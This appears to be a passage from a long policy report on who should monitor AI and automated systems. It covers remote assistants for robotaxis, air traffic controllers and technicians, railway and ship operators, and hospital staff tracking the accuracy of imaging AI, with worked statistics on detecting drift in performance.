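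Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the assistant an outdated picture. It may have, but an extra tenth of a second would hardly matter, because the car had already stopped and the bus kept its stop arms out. A poor camera angle or a careless glance seems at least as likely. The assistant may also have seen other vehicles passing and concluded that the signals were off. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. It opened its investigation in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

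A test on this exact task is the qualification most likely to have helped. Waymo could show assistants recordings of school buses in rain, in glare and partly hidden behind traffic, with their signals on or off. It could then send such questions only to people who almost never mistook an active bus for an inactive one. California's system of certifying assistants for each type of request could include such a test, but does not require one.

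Better design might have prevented the incident even with the same assistant. The car's prompt combined two questions, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean either that it was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions would have made the assistant look specifically for the lights and stop arms. The software could also have compared each answer with what the car's cameras detected.

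Every company told Markey's office that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but a car in Austin followed such advice. It had stopped correctly, then drove on after a person answered "No" to its question. Yet if the software never accepted "No", the question would be pointless, and a car might wait indefinitely behind a parked bus whose lights were off.

As a compromise, the car should wait if an assistant says that the signals are on. This usually delays its passengers by about a minute. If the assistant says that they are off, the car should ask a second assistant, who doesn't know the first answer, before driving past. If each assistant misses active signals in 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both would miss them in only one case in 10,000. In practice, the benefit would be smaller because both would see the same glare or bad camera angle.

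Waymo argues that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. According to CBS News, its cars had received at least two dozen citations for school-bus violations in Austin by January 2026, while human drivers there had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so these totals do not show which are safer per encounter with a school bus. Even if Waymo is right, a second check for a stopped car takes little enough effort to be worthwhile.

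### What federal rules could add

The most detailed federal proposal is part of the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a large transport bill. The proposal covers driverless lorries and other commercial vehicles, but would not affect ordinary robotaxis. The House transportation committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026 (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The full House had not passed it at that point, although the source is titled *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*.

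The law firm Sidley and the trade publication FreightWaves disagree about who would need a licence to operate a commercial vehicle under the BUILD America 250 Act. According to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, all safety drivers, remote drivers and remote assistants would need one. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* limits the requirement to those who drive, which would exclude assistants who only give advice. The difference matters to Aurora, whose assistants advise lorries and currently need only an ordinary driving licence. Both sources report that remote staff would have to be in the United States.

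There is a decent argument for the broader version, because an assistant who sends a lorry on a detour has to consider low bridges and weight limits, which rarely matter to car drivers. California's rules forbid remote staff from choosing lorry routes with ordinary mapping apps alone, because these don't show where a large vehicle may legally go. Training for a commercial licence would teach assistants some of this, although a short course on routes might do so more cheaply.

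The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for driverless commercial vehicles. For robotaxis, Mondaq reports that NHTSA invited comments in July 2026 on its first update of federal guidance since 2017. The topics include remote assistance, but companies do not have to follow the guidance.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has also announced legislation on where assistants may work, how much delay is acceptable, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. The reporting rules could be the most useful part. If companies had to disclose how many questions their assistants answer, how many answers are wrong and what the vehicles then do, regulators could see which qualifications reduce errors. They could compare assistants in Michigan with those in the Philippines, or experienced lorry drivers with people who have only a car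 licence.

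## Who should monitor AI in air traffic control, railways and shipping?

Air traffic controllers and railway signallers have long directed vehicles remotely, so their professions have had far more time than robotaxi companies to work out what people doing this work need to know. Air traffic control is the best model for monitoring AI. Controllers hold a licence for particular positions in a particular control centre, while a separate profession of electronics specialists keeps the equipment working. Railways have a weaker version of this arrangement. The new international code for autonomous ships borrows from it but leaves most training details for later.

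### How air traffic controllers qualify

To direct aircraft in the EU, an air traffic controller needs a licence from a national authority, a rating for a kind of service, such as approach control, and a unit endorsement for particular sectors or working positions at one centre. A controller with twenty years' experience in Lyon would therefore have to train and pass an assessment in Marseille before working there unsupervised.

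A unit endorsement lasts at most three years. To renew it, a controller must have worked enough hours at the position, taken refresher training that includes emergencies, and passed an assessment. The company or agency that runs the centre organises the scheme, but the national authority has to approve it. North American grid operators do not have to take a regular retest like this.

Under EU rules, if the centre's safety assessment of an equipment change concludes that controllers need training, they must complete it before they work with the change, whereas NERC allows six months. The weak point in the EU rule is the safety assessment. A centre could conclude that a new version of its conflict-prediction software needs no training because the screen looks the same, even though the software now makes different mistakes.

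AI is becoming easier to fit into this system. *ED Decision 2026/004/R* (2026), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), supports a change to competency-based training, in which trainees must reach set performance standards. It also allows some training to be virtual. The decision is not about AI, but a centre that already measures performance on a simulator could easily add an exercise in which the software recommends an unsafe course.

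### The people who maintain the equipment

Air traffic safety electronics personnel (ATSEP) look after the radar, radios, navigation aids and computers that controllers depend on. EU rules define them as the people competent to operate and maintain this equipment, take it out of service and put it back. They start with basic training, then qualify in a field such as surveillance or data processing, and then earn a rating on the system they will work on. They need continuing training after that.

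The employer trains and assesses the technicians. They have no common European licence, although some countries have their own. This imbalance between technicians and controllers is strange, because a controller's mistake usually affects a few aircraft, while a technician's can affect every screen in the room.

The mid-air collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, which killed all 71 people on the two aircraft, is a strong argument for keeping controllers and technicians in close contact. Technicians at the Zurich control centre were working on the radar system that night, which left it in a reduced mode without its visual collision warning. The main telephone lines were also out of service. One controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach Zurich by phone. According to the German investigators,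 the written instructions for the work had not explained which functions the controllers would lose.

Zurich's radar software did not use AI, but controllers would need the same kind of warning before technicians worked on an AI tool's data feed.

### Who notices what

In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example, AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecast each aircraft's path, warn of conflicts and recommend ways to resolve them. The tools could fail, for example, by recommending a solution to one conflict that creates another.

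Controllers do the real-time oversight as part of their ordinary work. They can accept, adjust or reject a recommendation, check with a pilot or supervisor, or temporarily switch from a function to manual procedures. Supervisors monitor the tools and the controllers' workload across several sectors. For systemic oversight, Gaube and colleagues propose experienced controllers, the centre's system and safety engineers, and the developers and data scientists who can retrain the model. They don't mention ATSEP, who would suit this group because they already know how data flow between the centre's systems.

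A wrong wind estimate shows why all of them are needed. If the software underestimates a tailwind by 20 knots, its forecast of an aircraft's position will be off by almost 7 nautical miles after 20 minutes. Controllers commonly keep en-route aircraft at the same height at least 5 nautical miles apart, so the software could miss a real conflict. The controller may notice on radar that the aircraft is ahead of its forecast. ATSEP are better placed to discover that the weather feed stopped an hour ago. If the feed is fine and the model handles strong winds badly, a data scientist would have to compare thousands of forecasts with what the aircraft did. She could do this only if the centre had logged the wind estimates behind each forecast, the kind of record Gaube and colleagues recommend.

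It is less clear who may switch the tool off. In the example, both controllers and supervisors can disable a malfunctioning system, but Gaube and colleagues also warn that unclear responsibilities between the two could make oversight fail. A sensible rule would let any controller stop using the tool at her own desk, leave decisions for the whole room to the supervisor, and require ATSEP to find the fault before the tool returns to service. If the fault is in the model, a data scientist should also have to approve the tool's return. The common European training subjects for ATSEP date from 2017 and do not include machine learning as a separate subject.

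### What the aviation regulators say

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they do without a person. The descriptions below follow a paper that EASA (2026) wrote for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, with invented examples from air traffic control:

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no link to a decision | Sorts old incident reports by topic |
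| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Suggests a new heading for an aircraft |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Splits a busy sector in two unless the supervisor objects |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Keeps delivery drones apart with nobody watching each flight |

A higher level doesn't always require more training. At level 1, a controller has to notice bad advice, which her ordinary skill helps her do. Level 2 is probably the hardest for the person in charge, because she does less of the work herself but may have to undo a decision quickly. At level 3, there is little real-time oversight, and the responsibility falls mainly on the people who set the limits and study the records.

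EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics for levels 1 and 2. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to each part of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft technical guidance that extends to level 3, where the person may be somewhere else or absent.

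These documents contain little about what a controller would have to learn. In the conference paper, EASA includes training in a "clear and workable human role", along with responsibility, alerts, override and recovery, and warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. This is a good question, but it doesn't establish how many hours of training a centre should provide or what score it should require. The first proposal responds to the part of the AI Act that contains the design duty in Article 14, so any requirement for controllers will probably have to come from the second proposal or the licensing rules.

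EASA thinks that a software tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. That makes sense when an engineer repeats the whole calculation. It would be risky if a company counted a busy employee's quick look as verification, since even the specialists in the knee-scan experiment accepted some wrong advice.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both regulates aviation and runs the air traffic system. Its controllers qualify separately for each position at a particular facility, and its own technicians certify that radar and other systems are fit for use. In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety assurance, the FAA favours introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is low. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in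 use. It also warns against treating AI like a person, because responsibility has to remain with people.

The distinction between learned and learning AI matters for qualifications because a controller's test result on one version of a tool means less each week if the tool keeps learning. The roadmap does not create a qualification for people who monitor AI, and its section on workforce readiness is about the FAA's own staff. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the FAA was in the group that helped develop EASA's first proposal. This makes similar American rules somewhat more likely but does not commit the FAA to them.

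### Drivers, signallers and supervisors of driverless trains

European train drivers need two documents. The national safety authority issues a licence, which is valid for ten years and confirms basic fitness and general knowledge. The employer issues a certificate that lists the routes and types of train the driver may work with, and must check the driver's knowledge of them at least every three years. A driver who changes employer keeps the licence but needs a new certificate.

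Dispatchers decide which train goes first when there is a delay, and signallers set the route. On some railways one person does both. The EU has no common licence for either job, so employers train and authorise them under their own safety management systems, following some general EU requirements. In 2024 the US railway regulator adopted rules under which railway companies certify dispatchers and, separately, the employees who maintain signals. This resembles the division between controllers and ATSEP, except that the companies issue both certificates.

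On a partly automated line, software accelerates and brakes while a driver in the cab watches the track and takes over when something goes wrong. On a more automated one, an attendant travels with the passengers, and on a fully automated one there may be no staff on board at all. The credentials become weaker as the automation increases:

| Role | Main credential in the EU | What changes as automation rises |
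|---|---|---|
| Train driver | State licence and employer's certificate | Drives less and watches more, then leaves the train |
| Dispatcher or signaller | Employer's authorisation | Approves plans that software proposes, then supervises software that carries them out |
| Remote supervisor of a driverless line | National rules and employer's authorisation | Takes over the driver's duties in an emergency, usually for many trains |

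EU countries can exempt metros from the rules on train drivers, and most driverless lines are metros. A city could therefore replace a hundred drivers with a few remote supervisors, and no EU rule would require those supervisors to hold a comparable certificate.

A railway that removes its drivers can lose a way of detecting faults, as an incident on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales showed in October 2017. After a signalling computer restarted, it stopped sending temporary speed limits to trains. One train passed a level crossing at about 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h. The signallers had no reason to intervene because their screen wrongly showed that the limits were in place, according to Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch. The fault was discovered because a driver reported a problem with the information in his cab.

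On a driverless train, nobody would have been in the cab to make that report. Remote supervisors would need a second source of evidence, such as a separate program that compares each train's speed with the list of limits. They would also need to know the line and its trains well enough to handle a stalled train in a tunnel or a door that won't close. The simplest way to ensure this would be to extend to them the certificate that employers issue to drivers, with its checks every three years. The full driving licence seems unnecessary, because they would rarely need a driver's skill at braking smoothly.

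### AI assistants for dispatchers

The European research project AI4REALNET is developing AI assistants for people who run power grids, railways and airspace. Its partners include the grid companies RTE and TenneT, the Swiss and German railways and Portugal's air traffic service. *AI for the operation of critical infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes three simulators, one for each field, in which the project can train the assistants.

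*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to reschedule trains after a disruption. In the first, the AI detects a problem, decides what to do and does it, while a supervisor reviews its performance and adjusts settings such as which trains have priority. In the second, the dispatcher and the AI both look for solutions and check each other's suggestions. In air traffic control, a supervisor now decides when to split or merge sectors of airspace, without an integrated tool to help. The planned AI would predict when a change is needed and either recommend it or make it automatically.

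The first railway design is mostly systemic oversight and the second is mostly real-time oversight, so they require different people. In the first, the person who adjusts priorities needs to see how a small change can delay trains across the country hours later. In the second, the person who works through each disruption with the AI has to be a good dispatcher, but gets regular practice at finding solutions without waiting for the AI, which should reduce the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

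How much time people have to check the AI's recommendations also matters. In their discussion of power grids, Mussi and colleagues define the "last time to decide" as the deadline for an action to take effect minus the time it takes to carry out. The idea also applies to railways. If a train reaches a junction at 10:20 and changing its route takes three minutes, the dispatcher has to decide by 10:17. If the AI makes its recommendation at 10:16, she has one minute to check it and may only have time to approve it. A railway could record how much time its dispatchers get, and treat the AI as acting by itself whenever they get too little.

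Both publications present plans and research directions rather than results from experiments with staff, so they provide no evidence yet of how often dispatchers or controllers catch the assistants' mistakes. The simulators would be well suited to measuring this, for example by giving experienced dispatchers the same disruptions under both railway designs.

### A captain on shore

Shipping rules traditionally assume that the captain, or master, is on board. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has adopted a code for cargo ships that operate partly or wholly by themselves or under remote control. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 for ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, but it is not mandatory (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). IMO aims to complete a mandatory version by 2030. IACS (2026), the association of the bodies that inspect and classify ships, reports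 that this version should enter into force in 2032.

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* keeps a human master responsible for every ship at all times, whatever the software does. The master can work from a remote operations centre on land, but must be on board if anyone else is. Masters can take turns during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at a time and each has enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The master must also approve the voyage plan and have the means to intervene.

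Remote operators run some or all of a ship's functions from a remote operations centre. They should have qualifications at least equal to those required by STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and certificates. They also need training in remote operation, an assessment of their ability, familiarisation with each ship they are assigned to, and emergency drills. These requirements are stricter than California's rules for remote assistants for self-driving cars, who need only an ordinary driving licence and their employer's training.

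Another paragraph of the Code is less firm. It says only that national authorities "may" consider the STCW standards for jobs at a remote centre, which the Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* also notes. During the negotiations, one delegation argued that nobody has enough experience to decide whether a remote centre should count as an extension of the ship's bridge, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.

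The committee agreed to proceed in three steps: the Code's general provisions, then guidance based on experience, and later mandatory training standards. It also postponed a Saudi proposal to add provisions on how people and automation interact. There is therefore no binding international competence standard for remote control centres. In the meantime, a national authority could adopt the voluntary standard published by DNV, a Norwegian classification society, which has a companion scheme for certifying operators.

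Some of the Code's demands will be hard to meet however well people are trained. People responsible for a ship should always be ready to take over from the software "without risk to the outcome of the task". On a calm ocean crossing, that could mean watching a screen for days while nothing happens, which people do badly. The Code asks companies to design watchkeeping duties that keep staff attentive, but does not explain how. National authorities may also count remote work as sea service when officers renew their certificates. That is practical, but an officer could then go many years without feeling how a ship behaves in heavy seas. Regular simulator sessions with the automation switched off would be a reasonable condition for renewal.

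### One operator, several ships

A centre needs a separate certificate for each autonomous ship it operates. A national authority that has approved the centre's operators to control one ship may have to review that approval when the centre adds a second.

A simple calculation supports this caution. If each ship needs an operator's full attention 5% of the time, at random, an operator with four ships would have two or more needing attention at once for about 20 minutes a day. With ten ships, this would happen for about two hours a day, or six times as long for two and a half times as many ships. The real overlap would probably be longer, because a storm or a failed satellite link can affect several ships together.

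The Code requires that dedicated staff, including the master, can take control of a ship when an emergency alarm sounds and keep it until the emergency is over. A centre therefore needs other people who already know the remaining ships those staff were handling and can take them over. An operator's qualification depends on the number of ships as much as on the certificate, since someone who is competent with two ships may not be competent with eight.

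According to IMO's report, Japan is testing the arrangement with four vessels and two remote centres. Trials like this could measure how quickly operators notice a problem on one ship while busy with another. The results would give IMO better grounds for its mandatory standards than seafaring tradition alone.

### What the three fields have in common

All three fields tie permission to work to a particular system, repeat at least some checks, and treat using a system and maintaining it as different jobs, though they do so with very different strictness:

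| | Air traffic control (EU) | Railways (EU) | Autonomous ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for a particular system | Endorsement for positions at one centre | Driver's certificate for routes and types of train | Familiarisation with each ship, and a certificate for the centre |
| Repeated checks | At least every three years | At least every three years for drivers | Officers renew their certificates every five years |
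| Who maintains the system | ATSEP with a rating on the equipment | Signalling staff whom the employer authorises | "Qualified and authorised persons" |

The Code calls for maintenance staff who can monitor faults, verify their cause and correct them, but does not define their qualifications. Shipping already has a suitable profession in electro-technical officers, who maintain a ship's electrical and control systems and have their own certificate under STCW. A remote centre could require that certificate, plus training on its navigation software.

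Checks at fixed intervals don't suit software that suppliers can update at any time. The Code provides for additional surveys of a ship or its remote centre after major modifications, which can include software updates that affect compatibility, security or stability. National authorities could also retest the operators after the same modifications. Air traffic control could do this with little new law, by treating any update that changes a tool's typical errors as a change that requires training before controllers use it.

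## Who should monitor AI in hospitals?

The clinician who treats a patient or reports a scan should decide whether to accept each AI output, because she knows the patient's history and can often check the image herself. Tracking a tool's performance across hundreds of patients is a different job, and no hospital profession is trained for all of it. A medical physicist is probably the best person to lead this tracking for imaging tools, with a data scientist to do the statistics and a senior radiologist who can suspend the tool. A clinical informatician would be a better lead for software that works from patient records, such as a sepsis prediction tool.

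### Who may accept or reject an output?

The American College of Radiology, the main organisation of American radiologists, approved guidance on imaging AI in May 2026, according to its *First practice parameter for imaging AI*. The guidance, *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, recommends that only a "qualified end-user" use such a tool, meaning a licensed physician who could do the same work without the AI and who has training in the tool. The college does not intend its guidance to set a legal standard of care.

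This is a sensible rule for whoever signs the report. In the knee-scan experiment, the clinicians who were best at the task were also the hardest to mislead. But the rule excludes some of the people whom AI could help most, such as an emergency doctor at a small hospital at night who can't read a head scan as well as a radiologist. A radiologists' organisation also has an obvious interest in reserving the work for radiologists. A reasonable compromise would let the emergency doctor call a radiologist sooner if the software gives a warning, but not rule out a bleed because it gives none.

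Even an excellent clinician sees only her own cases and may not remember how often the software was wrong last month. The college therefore recommends that practices log every acceptance, rejection and override in a standard form.

### Who can track a tool across patients?

Five professions could plausibly do this work. The credentials below are the usual American ones:

| Profession | Usual credential | What they can see | What they often lack |
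|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | State medical licence and board certification | Images, reports and patients' histories | Time; statistics on other people's cases |
| Medical physicists | Graduate degree, residency and board certification; a licence in a few states | Scanners, image settings and image quality | Patients' outcomes; experience outside imaging and radiotherapy |
| Clinical informaticians | Board certification for physicians; voluntary certification for others | How results reach staff and what staff do with them | Knowledge of how scanners form images |
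| Biomedical engineers | Voluntary certification | Equipment faults, repairs and software versions | Training in diagnosis |
| Data scientists | None required | Error rates and differences between groups of patients | Clinical knowledge; authority over a department |

Medical physicists already test scanners, check image quality and investigate when a machine's results change. The college expects them to help validate AI tools at each site, monitor performance and assess how new equipment or scanning protocols affect a tool. It also suggests that they help define when a hospital should return to an earlier version of a tool or retire it. Much of this builds on their present work, but passing an examination in medical physics does not prove that someone can design a study of diagnostic accuracy.

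Clinical informaticians work on how information moves through a hospital. They can discover, for example, that a sepsis tool's warnings go to a nurse whose shift has ended. A data scientist looking only at predictions and diagnoses might conclude that the tool works well, even though nobody acts on its warnings in time.

The college's guidance doesn't include a separate role for biomedical engineers, which is a strange omission. They are often the first to know when someone replaces a detector or updates a machine's software. They are also the obvious people to watch AI built into bedside monitors and pumps, where a radiologist has no special expertise.

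The college gives data scientists the job of designing local tests and automating the flow of monitoring data. Their skills are essential, but a data scientist working alone may not notice that a diagnosis labelled correct in her data came from a hurried report that someone later amended.

Under the college's guidance, one person can fill several roles and regional groups or suppliers can do some of the work, so a practice does not need to employ a full-time member of each profession. But the college would keep suppliers out of a practice's decisions about their own products. It also expects a physician who has requested a tool to step aside when the governance group, the committee in charge of AI, decides on it. Both precautions also make sense when the committee decides whether to switch a tool off.

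### A new scanner and a worse triage tool

Suppose a hospital uses software to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on CT scans. The software moves suspicious scans up the queue, and for years it has found 90% of clots. The hospital then replaces one of its four scanners. The new machine produces slightly different images, on which the software finds only 80% of clots.

Each scanner produces 200 of these scans a month, of which 20 show a clot. On the new scanner, the software's misses would rise from two to four a month, spread over several radiologists, none of whom would have much reason to suspect a problem.

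The number of warnings wouldn't help much either. If the software also wrongly flags 5% of scans without a clot, the monthly total for the new scanner would fall from about 27 to 25. To see the change, someone has to check the new scanner separately, comparing the software's output with the final diagnosis.

After 80 confirmed clots, the team would expect 8 misses if nothing had changed and 16 if the software now found only 80% of clots. If they investigated whenever they saw 13 or more misses, they would investigate needlessly about 5% of the time when nothing had changed, and would detect a real fall to 80% about 84% of the time. At 20 confirmed clots a month, they would need four months of data.

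Larger falls are much easier to detect. The following figures assume that the team knows the old sensitivity well, accepts a false alarm about 5% of the time and wants at least an 80% chance of detecting the fall:

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed clots needed | Time with one scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | About 25 | Just over a month |
| 80% | About 80 | Four months |
| 85% | About 250 | About a year |

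If the team mixed the new scanner's results with those of the other three, overall sensitivity would fall only to 87.5%. They would then need roughly 950 confirmed clots to detect the drop, which would take a year even with four scanners. The medical physicist knows when the scanner changed, so she can tell the data scientist how to divide the data, which could save eight months.

These calculations are for a single check. A team that repeats the test every month is more likely to get at least one false alarm, so it needs a stricter threshold or a method designed for repeated checks.

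The hospital can count the clots that the software misses only if someone else finds them. Suppose the software misses 16 of 80 clots, and radiologists overlook four of those 16, partly because the software did not flag them. The hospital's records would then show 76 clots and 12 misses, just below the threshold. The software would therefore look more accurate as radiologists relied on it more. To find the overlooked clots, the hospital could ask a second radiologist to read a sample of unflagged scans without seeing the first report, and could check for patients who soon came back with a clot.

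The medical physicist may be able to find the cause faster. If she suspects one of the new scanner's image settings, and the hospital has kept the raw data, she can produce images from the same scans with the old and new settings and run the software on both sets. Suppose the software misses five clots with the new setting that it found with the old one, and finds no extra clots. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because five random changes would all be misses only about 3% of the time. If the new setting makes the software lose 10% of clots, she would need about 50 confirmed cases to expect five such misses. This test compares settings on one machine, so it can't detect a problem with the new machine's hardware.

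In the meantime, the hospital could put scans from the new machine back in their ordinary order and keep using the tool on the other three machines. The college recommends that practices decide in advance who has the authority to take a tool offline. The team should decide this, and how many misses would justify taking the tool offline, before the scanner arrives.

### England's clinical safety officers

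In England, clinical safety officers do some of this work. A national standard, DCB0160, requires organisations that deploy health software to assess how it could harm their patients and what would reduce the risk. A clinical safety officer reviews those risks and approves the safety case, the documented argument and evidence that the software is safe enough to use. The officer must be a registered health or care professional trained in clinical risk management. A companion standard, DCB0129, requires the manufacturer to have a safety officer and a safety case too.

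The hospital's assessment covers the software's introduction, use, updates and removal. For the clot software, it should list a scanner change as a hazard and record who will check performance afterwards. In their radiology example, Gaube and colleagues go further and give clinical safety officers the job of monitoring drift. Few officers will have the time or statistical training to do this themselves, but they can refuse to approve a tool until someone else agrees to do it.

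NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) still lists the 2018 version of DCB0160 as active. Health and care providers must "have regard to" the standard, which means they must consider it seriously but may depart from it if they have reason to. Parliament has since changed the underlying law to "must comply", but this stronger duty is likely to affect only future versions, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The review also acknowledges that the standards do not deal adequately with AI, and its focus groups wanted stronger requirements for monitoring after a system goes live.

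Compliance with clinical safety standards for digital health tools is poor in the NHS, and no national body routinely checks it. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Of the deployed tools for which they received assurance data, 17.3% had both safety cases and about 70% had neither. Only 13 organisations reported that all their tools were fully assured.

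The survey covered all kinds of digital health tools, so the rate for AI alone could be higher or lower. A missing safety case doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous, but a hospital that can't find one probably can't say who should respond when the software gets worse.

A shortage of staff time explains part of the problem. NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, had an average of 1.3 full-time-equivalent clinical safety officers, according to an August 2026 BMJ Group press release about a follow-up analysis. Oskrochi and colleagues had found an average of 107 deployed tools per trust. At that ratio, a full-time officer covers about 82 tools and has roughly 20 hours a year for each, including paperwork, meetings and updates. The actual time is probably less, because many officers do the work alongside another job, and some are medical directors or chief nurses with very little spare time.

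In a consultation that closed in September 2026, NHS England asked whether experienced people without a professional registration should be able to become clinical safety officers. It also asked about minimum qualifications, including formal qualifications in risk management and specific training in healthcare technology. Medical physicists in Britain register as clinical scientists, so they should already be eligible, but data scientists usually aren't.

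Opening the role to data scientists and engineers would help with the shortage, but someone who has never treated patients may not foresee how a busy ward will misuse a tool. Letting them qualify under a registered professional's supervision, one of the consultation's options, is better. A trust could then have an engineer do most of the analysis for an AI tool while a clinician still approves the safety case.

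### American hospitals mostly set their own rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell AI medical devices in the United States, but it doesn't tell hospitals whom to put in charge of monitoring them. Its requirements apply mainly to manufacturers. It encouraged them in draft guidance from January 2025 to plan how to monitor a device's performance after sale, and in September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure performance in real use, including performance drift.

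Hospitals must notify both the FDA and the manufacturer when a medical device may have caused a death, and the manufacturer when one may have caused a serious injury. This works reasonably well when a pump delivers the wrong dose. It is much less likely to reveal that software that detects clots now misses two more patients a month, because each case looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis.

The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes, which the manufacturer can then make without a new review. That spares patients a long wait for a better version, but a hospital may receive software that behaves differently from the version it tested. The college recommends that manufacturers notify customers before releasing a new version and that practices retrain users after every version change.

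The Joint Commission, the main organisation that accredits American hospitals, published broader guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, asks hospitals to name the people responsible for monitoring AI tools locally, test the tools regularly and give users training that fits their role. Tools that influence clinical decisions need more frequent checks than tools for paperwork. The person who leads the work should have suitable technical expertise, "ideally in AI if available", but needs no particular degree or certificate.

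*Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by the lawyers Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, points out that the guidance is not binding, though it shares themes with the FDA's guidance on AI devices. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, notes that the guidance leaves many details to hospitals, and that it is unclear who in the United States has to validate AI models or pay when they fail.

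The Joint Commission's guidance allows hospitals to let a supplier do some of the monitoring, which may be the only realistic option for a small hospital. But when the AI makes errors, the supplier has a commercial reason to look for a cause outside its own product, such as a new scanner. The hospital should therefore at least keep its own record of the AI's outputs and the final diagnoses.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission began offering a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems. It covers governance, monitoring and training, but not the quality of any AI product, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Hackensack Meridian Health, in New Jersey, was the first health system to earn it, according to its announcement, *HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI* (2026). The certificate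 shows that an organisation has a process for monitoring AI, but not whether its staff would notice if a system's sensitivity fell.

Radiology has more practical tools. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that compares AI outputs with findings that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. It covers about a dozen uses, including detecting pulmonary embolism, and lets a hospital compare its results with national figures. The College says the registry also tracks whether the software's input data remain stable. This could reveal a scanner change before the AI has missed enough clots to show a problem.

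This registry is the best American solution to the problem of small numbers. A hospital with five clots a month would need 16 months to collect 80 cases, while 20 similar hospitals could together collect them in less than one. But the registry relies on radiologists' reports, so it won't count a clot that both the software and the radiologist missed. Pooled data can also hide a fault that affects only one hospital, so each hospital still needs someone to check its own results.

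Through its ARCH-AI programme, the college also recognises practices that have a governance group, an inventory of their AI tools and a process for testing them. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined. A formal accreditation programme may follow, and AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that approval is expected in spring 2027.

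Survey results suggest that many hospitals need this help. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 survey used AI or predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins and those that belonged to a larger system were more likely to have checked locally. The survey doesn't prove that the others lacked staff, but poor and independent hospitals are the least able to hire a data scientist. Even a hospital that answered "yes" may have checked its model only once, and may not have checked it again after changing scanners.

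### When AI replaces a second reader

In breast screening, AI can change how many people check a result. European programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI sorted the mammograms by risk, so that most went to one radiologist and the riskiest went to two. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks.

Women whose mammograms were read with AI support had results at least as good as those whose mammograms had ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although this difference could be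 due to chance.

Earlier results from the trial had shown a 44% reduction in readings, from 200 to about 112 for every 100 women. This is equivalent to 88 women having one reader and 12 having two. A hospital that required two human readers for every mammogram would therefore use scarce radiologists' time without an obvious benefit to patients. But the trial did not test AI without any radiologist, so it doesn't support removing the last reader.

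Removing the second reader also removes a way to detect errors. When two radiologists disagree about a mammogram, staff know that at least one of them was wrong. If the AI gives a cancer a low score and the only reader misses it, nobody may find out until the woman develops symptoms, possibly a year or more later.

The team at a single screening programme would learn slowly from such cases. If the programme screens 20,000 women a year and normally has 31 cancers diagnosed between screenings, the team would need about three and a half years to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% rise in these cancers. Some of the time saved should therefore go to a second, independent reading of a random sample of low-risk mammograms. National cancer registries could also combine results from programmes that use the same software.

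### What can a physician add to a better diagnostician?

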